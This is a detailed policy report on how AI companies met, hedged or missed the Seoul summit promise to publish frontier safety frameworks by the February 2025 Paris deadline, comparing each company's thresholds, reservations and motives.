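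The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Inflection scored 37%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Protection of model weights was the lowest-scoring commitment, averaging 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

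The three companies that published frameworks first also have the three highest scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they generally keep their promises, because Wang and colleagues counted safety frameworks among the documents they searched, and Microsoft, Amazon and Meta didn't have one yet at the end of 2024. The scores also measure disclosure more than conduct, since a company could protect its model weights well and say nothing about it.

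The scores also don't predict very well who published later. Ten of the 16 companies also signed the Seoul commitments, and Inflection, which scored lowest of the ten, had no framework by December 2025. IBM had none either, though its score of 53% was higher than those of Nvidia (50%) and Cohere (43%), which had both published.

### Why the richer companies waited

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were far larger than Anthropic, which wrote its policy with substantial advice from ARC Evals, so lack of money can't explain why they waited. Pressure from the home government doesn't explain the difference either, because all seven companies had received the same requests. Six were American, and the seventh, Google DeepMind, was the London-based laboratory of an American company.

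The early publishers kept the weights of their most advanced models to themselves or shared them only with close partners. Their leaders had warned publicly about extinction from AI, and they employed people to work on severe risks. OpenAI, for example, had one team for catastrophic misuse and another for controlling AI much smarter than people, to which it had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time. Inflection was much like them, with its own safety team and restricted access to its models. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) warned that AI might overtake people at every cognitive task within a decade. Yet Inflection did not publish a framework, so these traits may have helped but weren't enough on their own.

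The business-model explanation fits Microsoft and Meta better. Microsoft got its frontier models from OpenAI and told the UK government to read its answers alongside OpenAI's. It could reasonably have seen publishing a framework as OpenAI's job.

Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and its answer lost most of its points on protecting weights and preventing misuse. A policy like Anthropic's could have threatened Meta's strategy of releasing weights. Anthropic required the expert tests for a level 3 model to cover any release of the model's weights, and warned that a model released this way might be unable to pass because users could train away its safeguards.

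Amazon's answer is harder to explain. It was short, strong on the physical security of data centers and thin on risk management. One possible explanation comes from MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), in which Matthew Gray describes Amazon as an experienced technology company that "wants to sell products to customers", and Microsoft as focused on short-term security. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI, judges AI companies severely. Gray overstates his case when he writes that Microsoft never mentions biological risks, since Microsoft promised outside tests related to biosecurity for any highly capable new models it might train. But that promise concerned models Microsoft had yet to build, which fits the view that it did not yet see itself as a frontier developer.

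Two rivals published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs seventeen months after Anthropic, having promised in Seoul to do so by a fixed date.

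## The Seoul promise and the Paris deadline, May 2024 to February 2025

Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, promised in Seoul on 21 May 2024 to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, in France. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, which gave them a little under nine months.

### What the companies signed

The text published by the UK government contains eight commitments. Under the first four, each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also promised to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other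 four cover investment in these methods, internal accountability, public transparency and outsiders' role in checking the company's work.

The companies kept considerable freedom. Each one chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It can withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It can also change its approach if it publicly explains why. The text is firmer about the thresholds themselves. A company should give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold.

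Tech Monitor reported at the time that the companies had no common definition of these thresholds. On the second day of the summit, 27 governments and the European Union promised to develop shared thresholds, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

The commitments were voluntary and set no penalty for missing the deadline. When a reporter asked the UK technology department when it would push for mandatory rules, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, which reported this reply, also noted that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but that Politico had found three of them had not yet given it access.

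TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the sixteen by country. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and Zhipu (China).

The UK government added the four later signatories, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, to its list on 7 February 2025, though they may have agreed earlier. The commitments set no separate date for latecomers, so these four formally had three days to meet the Paris deadline. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted this in January and suggested that similar commitments within China could lead to more common ground in Paris.

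### The days before Paris

By the end of January 2025, only Naver and Magic had joined the three early publishers. Then most of the rest arrived almost together.

| Date in February 2025 | Company | What it published | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Meta | First framework | Dated announcement |
| 4 | Google | Revised framework | A researcher's post that day |
| 6 | G42 | First framework | Apparent timestamp in the file's web address |
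| 7 | IBM | Statement on AI governance | Dated post |
| 9 or soon after | Amazon | First framework | File name ending in "final-2-9" |
| 10 | xAI | Draft framework | File name |
| By 19 | Microsoft | First framework | Month on the cover, and a review dated 19 February |
| Day unknown | Cohere | First framework | Month in the file name |

The dates for Meta and Google are firmer than those for G42, Amazon and xAI. Longterm Wiki keeps a dated copy of Meta's announcement, and DevX reproduces the post in which the Google researcher Anca Dragan announced the revision "today". The other three dates are inferred from file names and links, so those documents may have become public slightly later. For xAI, there is a file dated the day of the deadline as well as the later one that METR linked.

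IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) and Google's revision both show companies working to the same deadline, though neither counts as a first framework. IBM's paper refers to the Seoul commitments in its first sentence.

### Meta: what "uniquely" means

Meta published its framework a week before the deadline. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it starts from possible disasters rather than model abilities. For each disaster, Meta (2025) describes a threat scenario, which is an essential step towards it, and then tests how much a model would help someone carry out that step. If the model gives no significant help, the risk is moderate and Meta can release it. If the help is significant, the risk is high and Meta will not release the model. If the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the risk is critical and Meta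 stops development.

Meta's glossary defines "uniquely" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Suppose a rival has already released a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon, and Meta builds another that can do the same. The novice could use the rival's model, so on a literal reading Meta's is not critical. Meta also limits the framework to disasters that nobody could cause with existing tools, so the rival's release might put this disaster out of scope. These definitions can have a similar effect to an exception for reckless competitors, though the framework has no explicit one.

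Meta can also lower a model's risk level after the model appears to reach critical. It pauses and looks for other barriers between the scenario and the disaster. If it finds one, it adds new scenarios to the framework and can move the model down to high. This is reasonable up to a point, since an attacker who can complete one step may still fail at the next, but it lets the company change a threshold after a model has crossed it.

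Meta also promises to protect a critical model from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", while the Seoul text has no such allowance for cost.

### Microsoft: a promise to pause

In 2023 Microsoft described a board that reviewed models above certain thresholds, but did not state them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) states the thresholds and traces its origin to the Seoul promise.

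Microsoft tests models in two stages. It first runs general benchmarks, such as reasoning and software engineering, on any model that it expects to be at the frontier or that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train. A model that shows frontier abilities then goes through deeper tests for three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to do expert work autonomously. Microsoft rates each danger low, medium, high or critical, and has to bring any high or critical rating down to medium or low before release. If it finds a risk that it can't reduce enough, it will pause development and deployment.

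That is close to what the Seoul text asks for. Microsoft's discretion lies in the rating. It considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including other companies' open-weight models, so its assessment depends partly on what rivals release. Executives or their delegates make the final decision, and the case put to them must argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft expected to revise the document significantly, and its revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) repeats that expectation.

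### Amazon: deployment only

When Amazon signed the commitments, it said they were in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort", as AWSInsider (2024) reported. The strictest commitment covers both developing and deploying a model. In the framework it published nine months later, Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold until it has adequate safeguards, but it doesn't promise to stop developing the model. Some passages limit the promise to *public* deployment, which would leave use inside the company uncovered.

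The thresholds are clear enough for outsiders to discuss. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it gives a non-expert enough help, beyond public research and tools, to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. The threshold for automated AI research is much harder to reach, because the model would have to replace human researchers entirely. A model that did most of the research under human direction would fall below it.

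This was still a large change from Amazon's thin answer to the UK government in 2023. Amazon thanked METR for feedback on the draft and promised to publish information about its safety evaluations with each frontier model launch. In July 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to a specific model.

### xAI: a draft with blanks

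xAI's draft (2025) was for "future models not currently in development", so on the day of the deadline it did not apply to any model that xAI was selling or training.

xAI's thresholds were placeholders. For example, it would count its safeguards as adequate only if the protected model scored within a limit of "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology. The best language models at the time scored 35.4% and expert virologists 22.1%, so a 15% limit would have been demanding. The example limit for lying on a test that puts the model under pressure was much looser, at less than 50% of cases. xAI said it would choose the real numbers in a later version. It also said the benefits of releasing a model could conceivably outweigh a high risk on some benchmark, for instance if the model helped defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers.

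Ten days later, xAI loosened the draft slightly. The new version let the company's chatbot, Grok, answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, including through an internet search.

Both versions promised an update within three months. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported on 13 May that xAI had missed that deadline too. The version that replaced the draft is dated 20 August 2025, which narrows the uncertainty about xAI in the signatories' curve. If only a finished document counts, half of the 17 companies had published by August 2025, about fifteen months after Seoul, rather than possibly as late as December.

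### Why a date without a penalty worked

Too many frameworks appeared in February 2025 for the timing to be chance. From the Seoul summit to the end of January, developers that had not yet published a framework did so at a rate of roughly 1.5% a month. The rate jumped to 40% in February, then fell to zero after Nvidia's publication for the rest of the period that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers.

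The documents support the explanation that the companies published to meet the Paris deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all cite the Seoul commitments. xAI's draft doesn't, but without a deadline the company would have had little reason to release a draft with so much left blank that day.

Because the deadline was fixed, a company still working on its framework after 10 February had broken its promise. Publication was also unusually easy to check. Anyone could compare the government's list of sixteen companies with their websites, whereas it took reporting by Politico to reveal that companies had not given the UK's testers access to their models.

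Outside organizations also made the frameworks easier to compare. METR had compared the first three in August 2024, which gave later publishers a list of parts to include. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded all sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It released the tracker only after the deadline, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), so the grades can't have caused the cluster, though companies might have expected somebody to grade them. Grading didn't reliably improve the texts either. xAI's looser draft is dated 20 February, the day after Midas announced its results.

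Companies may also have reacted to each other. Once Meta and Google had published on consecutive days, a rival with a finished framework had less reason to worry about publishing early and might look worse if it came last. This probably affected the day companies published more than their decision to write a framework, because Amazon could hardly have drafted one, consulted METR and obtained approval within a week. Imitation and a shared deadline would both produce release dates this close together, so the dates can't show which was responsible.

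Six of the original sixteen signatories still had no framework on METR's list in March 2025, even though they had the same deadline as the others and had also been publicly named.

### Whether hedged texts kept the promise

Midas found that ten of the sixteen companies had left at least one component of the promise unfulfilled. The ten included Mistral, which had published no framework, as well as Meta and xAI. If Midas counted the same six companies as METR did as having no framework, the other four had published something that Midas judged incomplete. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

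The four large American publishers fell short in different ways.

| | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | In words | In words | In words | Example numbers |
| Promise not to deploy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promise to halt development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Main reservation | Model must be "uniquely" dangerous | Risk depends partly on rivals' models | Covers public deployment | Benefits may outweigh risks |

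Google made the most explicit reservation that week. Its revised framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Critics objected that nothing in the Seoul text lets a company drop its promise because others are doing worse. They also read Meta's phrase "commercially practicable" as permission to do whatever suited the company.

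The critics are right about the text. Its condition for stopping is whether a company can keep the risk below its own threshold, regardless of what competitors do. Making safeguards depend on rivals is also a practical problem, because if every company waits for the others, each can follow its framework and none has to stop.

But a document with a reservation can still have value. The Seoul text left thresholds and judgement to the companies, so Microsoft's use of executive discretion is compatible with it. By that standard, Microsoft kept the promise in substance and Amazon kept the part about deployment. Meta included a rule for stopping, though it might seldom apply. xAI met the deadline, but its document did not yet do what the promise required.

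Publishing also gave outsiders something to hold the companies to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now uses these documents as a point of reference. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, had found that the largest developers weakened key safety commitments as their models improved.

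### From Paris to New Delhi

The Seoul commitments used the Paris summit only as a deadline. They set up no procedure for companies to present their frameworks there and no body to decide whether a framework was good enough. The mood had also changed. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, writes that speakers in Paris emphasized the benefits of AI over its risks, which disappointed some civil society groups and left the future of the commitments uncertain.

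ITU listed the next summit, in New Delhi, India, for 19 and 20 February 2026. There is no firm evidence that the meeting set a second deadline for the remaining signatories, so 10 February 2025 is still the only voluntary publication date to measure them against.

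## Smaller and non-US developers that published on time

Naver, Magic, G42 and Cohere had also published frameworks by the end of the Paris summit. Their models were well behind those of the leading developers, and Magic had only about two dozen employees. The sizes below are approximate.

| Company | First published | Size at the time | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver (South Korea) | 17 June 2024 | Over 4,000 staff, nearly 10 trillion won in yearly revenue | HyperCLOVA X |
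| Magic (United States) | By 29 August 2024 | 23 staff, $465 million raised | LTM-2-mini |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 6 February 2025 | Thousands of staff, $1.5 billion from Microsoft | Jais 70B |
| Cohere (Canada) | 11 February 2025 | A few hundred staff, nearly $1 billion raised | Command R+ |

Much of the cost of following a framework comes from the tests, which need biologists, security experts and engineers. A developer whose models are clearly too weak to be dangerous can put off most of that cost if it commits in advance to a measurable threshold at which the full tests begin.

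### Naver's quarterly check

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, announced its framework on 17 June 2024, 27 days after its promise in Seoul. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, says Naver unveiled it at the Seoul summit, but the company's own release is better evidence for the date.

The framework covered two risks. Naver defined the first, loss of control, as AI causing the "severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was misuse, for example to develop biochemical weapons. Naver (2024) aimed to evaluate its most capable systems for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if performance had grown sixfold. It proposed training compute as a rough measure of performance.

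If Naver had just evaluated a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, its next evaluation would come after three months or when it had a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whichever came first. If its training compute grew fourfold a year, sixfold growth would take more than 15 months, and Naver would have done five quarterly evaluations by then. The sixfold rule would therefore matter only if Naver suddenly trained a much larger model.

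Naver specified when its staff should test systems but not which results should worry them, saying only that it would look for signs of alarm. Its rules on misuse were more definite and depended on a system's purpose and its need for safeguards. Naver would release a general-purpose system with little need for safeguards and then monitor it, but would hold back one with a high need until the safeguards were ready. It would release a special-purpose system, such as one for biochemistry, only to authorized users, or to nobody if the need for safeguards was high. The board of directors or its risk committee made the final decisions. Naver named universities as research partners but didn't credit any outside group with helping to write the framework.

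Naver's motive was at least partly commercial. It wanted to sell governments and companies abroad "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country builds around its own language and culture. Its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, linked the framework to that expansion, and The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called the framework the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. Naver was also a national champion in South Korea, which had just hosted the summit. It had attended the Bletchley summit, and by August 2024 Naver (2024) was describing HyperCLOVA X as a frontier model. The company probably wanted to be seen keeping its promise quickly, though Samsung, the other Korean signatory, was in the same position and had no framework on METR's list.

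Naver replaced its original framework on 7 July 2026 with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which calls the original a "Beta" and moves the focus from models to services such as search and shopping. The new version no longer mentions loss of control, biochemical weapons, quarterly evaluations or sixfold growth. Naver now asks whether a service could harm users, the public or the businesses around it physically, financially or through unfair discrimination. A service is assessed before launch if it is in a field that Korean law treats as high-impact and the possible harm is large.

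Naver argues that checking one model is no longer enough because its services now combine several models, its own and other companies'. That is a good reason to add checks on services, but it doesn't explain why Naver dropped the checks on its own models. Naver has more staff behind the new version, with an AI Safety Center set up in March 2026, and has put its review process to use. Lee reports that the process covered every stage of AI Tab, a product Naver unveiled in June 2026, from design to launch. But the new document doesn't say how Naver will test its most advanced models for severe risks, so it no longer meets the definition of a frontier safety framework. This report still uses Naver's original publication date.

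### The coding score in Magic's policy

Magic, which was building AI models to write software, had published its AGI Readiness Policy by 29 August 2024, when the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* came out with a link to it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Magic did not appear on the list of Seoul signatories until February 2025, so it seems to have had no deadline to meet.

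The policy's trigger is a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming-contest problems. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* gives a score of 48.8% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best coding models of mid-2024. Magic had therefore set its trigger at about the level of the frontier at the time.

Magic checks the score at the end of each training run. A score of 45% would trigger no new duties, but if the next model scored 52%, Magic would have to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it to the public. If the tests weren't ready by then, Magic would halt development until they were.

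The policy already outlines what those tests should look for. One cybersecurity warning sign is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws. Another is a model that gives a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power, a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic also lists automated AI research, models that copy themselves and fund themselves through cybercrime, and, possibly, help with biological weapons.

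This was a sensible design for a company of 23 people, because a single benchmark is easy to run and the consequence of passing 50% is definite. But because Magic tests only when a run ends, one large run could raise the score from well below 50% to far above it, and the company would have the dangerous model before it could test it. A coding score is also a poor guide to what a model knows about biology.

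Magic probably wrote its policy because it was trying to build very capable coding models, which could end up able to do AI research. The policy treats a model that could replace high-level machine-learning researchers as a danger. It also required little of the company while its models were below the trigger.

Magic's framework looks dormant. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still quotes the 50% trigger and the promise to write detailed tests later. METR's list of published policies gives no update for Magic, but the list isn't a complete record of revisions, since it gives none for Nvidia either. There is no firm evidence that a Magic model ever reached the trigger, though any coding model competitive in 2026 would be far past it.

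### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's draft is a template that other developers behind the frontier can fill in. It cites work from December 2024, so METR finished it after Naver and Magic had published. A developer that adopts it can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risks while three things are true:

- The model scores below a chosen limit on every one of a set of general tests, such as mathematics and programming.
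- It also scores below a limit on cheap tests related to specific dangers.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

As soon as one of these stops being true, the full framework takes effect.

METR leaves the limits blank but supplies scores to help developers choose them. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. METR advises setting the limit well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models. If a developer chose 45%, a model that scored 47% would trigger the full framework despite being far from expert level. The margin is needed because a benchmark only roughly measures whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

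The full framework requires thorough tests of the first model over a limit. The developer must repeat them every six months and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Before each scale-up, an outside organization must approve a written argument that the larger model won't cross a dangerous threshold without protections in place. The developer must also stop frontier development if, four weeks after testing begins, it can't confirm that its security matches the model's abilities.

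Magic's single coding score would miss a model that was poor at programming but good at biology, while METR's template would probably catch it but requires a few more benchmarks. METR also suggests using results from smaller models to forecast when a larger one will pass a limit, which would reduce the risk of a sudden jump in capability during one training run. METR says the later stages of the template may not be adequate for companies at the frontier.

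### G42 and its American partners

G42 (2025) announced its framework in a press release on 6 February 2025, which matches the date in the file's web address. METR and SaferAI helped develop the framework.

G42 has four levels of safeguards against misuse and four levels of security for model weights. The top security level should withstand state-backed theft attempts. If G42 can't reach the level of safeguards a model needs, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't reach the necessary security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

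G42's framework lets the company do less testing by relying on other developers' results. If another organization has tested a model thoroughly and found it definitely below a danger threshold, and G42's model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. It runs in-depth tests only if these first checks can't rule out a dangerous ability. METR's template allows a similar comparison.

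The presumption is reasonable for a general chatbot but weaker for a specialized model, which can score poorly on most benchmarks and still be dangerous in its own field. G42 says its work extends to molecular biology, and its framework acknowledges that AI tools for designing biological molecules need new measures. But in METR's summary, the framework has no equivalent of the template's third condition, under which special training on biological data is enough to trigger full testing.

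The press release also makes the framework sound broader than it is. It lists autonomous decision-making among the risks for which G42 has set thresholds, but G42's summary describes autonomous operation as something the company may add later.

G42 had strong reasons to reassure the United States. It depended on American chips, whose export to the Emirates required US government approval, and Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. The five partners named in the press release, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are all American. Detailed promises to protect model weights could help reassure suppliers and a government worried about where the technology might end up. But G42 doesn't mention export rules in the release. It presents the framework as a response to the Seoul commitments, and the date, four days before the Paris summit, also fits that explanation.

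G42 immediately put some of the framework into practice by setting up a four-person governance board and launching a public leaderboard that scores AI models on risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It also promised yearly outside reviews and a transparency report, the first of which should have appeared by about February 2026. A May 2026 copy of G42's framework page still offers the framework for download but doesn't mention a new version, a review or a report. The framework is still officially in force, but there is little public evidence of whether G42 follows it.

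### Cohere and its business customers

Cohere (2025) announced its framework on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. That was on time if the deadline was the end of the summit, but a day late if it was the opening.

Cohere linked the document to its Seoul promise but disagreed with much of the thinking behind that promise. It said it was "not focused on speculative risks". In the framework itself, Cohere (2025) argued that research on catastrophic risks was immature. For example, it said studies of biological weapons looked mainly at access to information, ignored the later steps an attacker would have to complete, and didn't systematically compare AI with an ordinary internet search.

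These were fair criticisms of some of the research. But thresholds exist to prepare a company for abilities its models don't have yet. Cohere chose to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", so it has no plan for other risks.

Cohere's framework rates each harm by its likelihood and severity in a business setting. Discriminatory summaries of job applications are rated high on both. Malware writing is rated high to very high in severity but low in likelihood, because employers usually control what staff do with company tools. Cohere acknowledges that the risks would differ if the same models were used in a consumer chatbot.

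Cohere's rule for launching a model is that tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. This guards against a new model behaving worse than the old one, but not against it being more capable. Suppose the old model complied with 2% of requests for malware but wrote code that didn't work, and the new one also complies with 2% but writes code that works. A test that counts only refusals would show no regression, so Cohere could launch a more dangerous model. The company's chief scientist makes the final decision on whether to launch.

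Some of Cohere's customers run its models on their own computers. Cohere can't see how these customers use the models and leaves monitoring to them. A bank with its own security department may do this well, but how well the safeguard works depends on the customer.

Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed Cohere's framework. How much credit it deserves is partly a matter of interpretation. In the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR did not count Cohere among the companies with deployment safeguards. By December METR did, although Cohere had not announced a new version of the framework.

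Cohere's motive is the easiest of the four to document. It sells to banks, hospitals and public bodies that need evidence of good security before they buy. Carahsoft, which resells technology to government agencies, offers them the framework as a Cohere white paper, and in May 2026 Cohere announced that it had received a high-level US security authorization for selling to federal agencies. The framework is useful as sales material, which may explain why it deals much more with data protection than with weapons.

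In December 2026, Cohere's website still described the February 2025 document as the first published version. By mid-2026, Cohere was advertising a newer model, Command A+, as its most powerful yet and offering it as open source, which means Cohere cannot monitor downloaded copies.

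## Signatories that published late or not at all, February 2025 onwards

Seven signatories outside China had no finished framework at the end of February 2025. Nvidia and xAI each published one later that year. There is no firm evidence that Mistral, Inflection or the Technology Innovation Institute ever did. IBM and Samsung offered other documents instead, but these don't deal with severe risks.

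| Company | What it published | Date | Building models near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Framework | Probably late March 2025 | No, by its own narrow definition |
| xAI | Final framework | 20 August 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral | None known | – | Yes, somewhat behind the leaders |
| Inflection | None known since Seoul | – | No, since 2024 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None known | – | No |
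| IBM | Statement on AI governance | 7 February 2025 | No |
| Samsung | Framework for AI on devices | February 2025 | No |

### Nvidia, a few weeks late

A public list still showed Nvidia without a framework in mid-March 2025, but the March edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes it among the companies that had published one. If both were up to date, Nvidia published in the second half of March, five to seven weeks after the Paris summit opened. The list may have been out of date, so Nvidia could have published earlier.

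Nvidia gives every model a score from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three becomes the model's rating. A frontier model automatically gets a 5, which means a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. The assessment scores each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

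The maximum score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. A hazard with a very low probability gets a 1 for frequency, so it cannot score above 16, however severe it is. The formula also has no term for the number of people harmed. An engineered pandemic could therefore score lower than a chatbot's frequent biased answers. But Simkin and colleagues add stress tests for extreme scenarios, and say Nvidia would restrict access to the weights of any model that showed frontier abilities before release.

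Nvidia later improved the text of its framework. In March, METR found three of the nine parts it considers common to such frameworks. By December it counted five, adding accountability and conditions for halting development.

### xAI's final text

xAI's final framework came 191 days after the Paris summit opened and about 100 days after the deadline xAI had set itself. xAI was plainly a frontier developer during that time. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, when all it had published was a draft that covered only future models.

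The final version says xAI may revoke accounts, temporarily shut down systems or notify the authorities, but it doesn't say who decides whether to release a model. METR gave the framework credit for accountability. But in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July, reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release.

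That criticism may be partly out of date, because the index's evidence sheets cite the August 2025 text, which xAI had already replaced. xAI (2025) last updated the replacement on 30 December 2025 and says that it complies with California's new law, which Zhang and colleagues note took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI therefore met the legal deadline, after missing a voluntary deadline and then its own.

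### Mistral

Mistral is based in Paris, where the summit that marked the deadline took place. In 2025 it also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for a document similar to a frontier safety framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. Mistral got an F in five of the six categories, including safety frameworks, and a D- for sharing information. The institute found no public framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

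Mistral continued frontier development after Seoul. Two months later it released Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of that size passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP once it has trained on about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral didn't disclose how many tokens it used, but Meta used about 15 trillion for a model it released the same week. In December 2025 Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. These models trailed the best American ones. Mistral's place in the index doesn't prove otherwise, because the institute also selects companies to represent each of three continents.

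Mistral's leaders have been openly sceptical about extreme risks. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence and that talk of it was "about creating God". During the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act, he argued that the law should regulate products built with AI rather than the underlying models. The institute's reviewers concluded that Mistral's leadership consistently plays down frontier risk and has no stated strategy for controlling more powerful systems.

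Mistral responded to the ranking in a statement to Axios. It said the index penalizes open models, that businesses using its weights can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk. Like Mensch's earlier position, this makes the user of a model responsible for its safety. On military work, the institute says Mistral also disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy its systems.

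The complaint is partly fair. One of the index's 37 indicators measures whether a company stops users from training away a model's safeguards, which is close to impossible once the weights are public. Outsiders can also examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. But a bank's controls on its own copy don't restrain a criminal who downloads another. Mistral alone decides whether to release the weights, and a framework would state in advance which test results would stop a release. Meta published such a framework while it was releasing the weights of its Llama models.

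The index's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, and there is no firm evidence that Mistral has published a framework since. It may have written one privately. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the rules behind the Code, so Mistral had a reason to prepare a document for regulators by then. The Seoul promise was to publish a framework, so a confidential filing would not keep it, and by early December 2026 Mistral was almost 22 months late.

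### Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute

Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after it lost most of the people who could have carried them out. In March it had released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. That same month, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff. The remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses. In November 2024 its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that Inflection was no longer competing to build next-generation models.

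In 2023, Inflection promised to enlarge its models in phases and check each one. By May 2024 it had little prospect of training a larger model, which explains the missing framework well but makes its signature puzzling.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded research center in Abu Dhabi, makes the open-weight Falcon models. Its largest, Falcon 180B, has 180 billion parameters and was among the world's biggest open models in September 2023. Training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a third of the EU threshold. The institute then turned to smaller models, such as the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 in May 2025. It was therefore behind the frontier at the deadline, but there is no firm evidence that it gave this or any other reason for not publishing. G42, the other signatory from the Emirates, was also behind the frontier and published on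 time.

### The substitutes from IBM and Samsung

IBM met the deadline with a post describing how it prepares data, trains and evaluates its Granite models, and improves them after release. The post also pointed to a guide for responsible use and to models that detect risky prompts. IBM said all this aligned with the "core objectives" of the Seoul commitments, but the post doesn't name any severe risk that IBM would test for or any result that would stop a release.

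The omission reflects what IBM sells. Its Granite models are small, mostly open, and intended for banks, telephone companies and hospitals, whose immediate worries are bias, data protection and errors. IBM describes AI as a tool whose performance depends on how people develop and use it. It also argues that open models are safer because more people can find and fix their flaws. This argument is stronger for a bug that IBM can patch in the next version than for a dangerous ability in a copy somebody has already downloaded.

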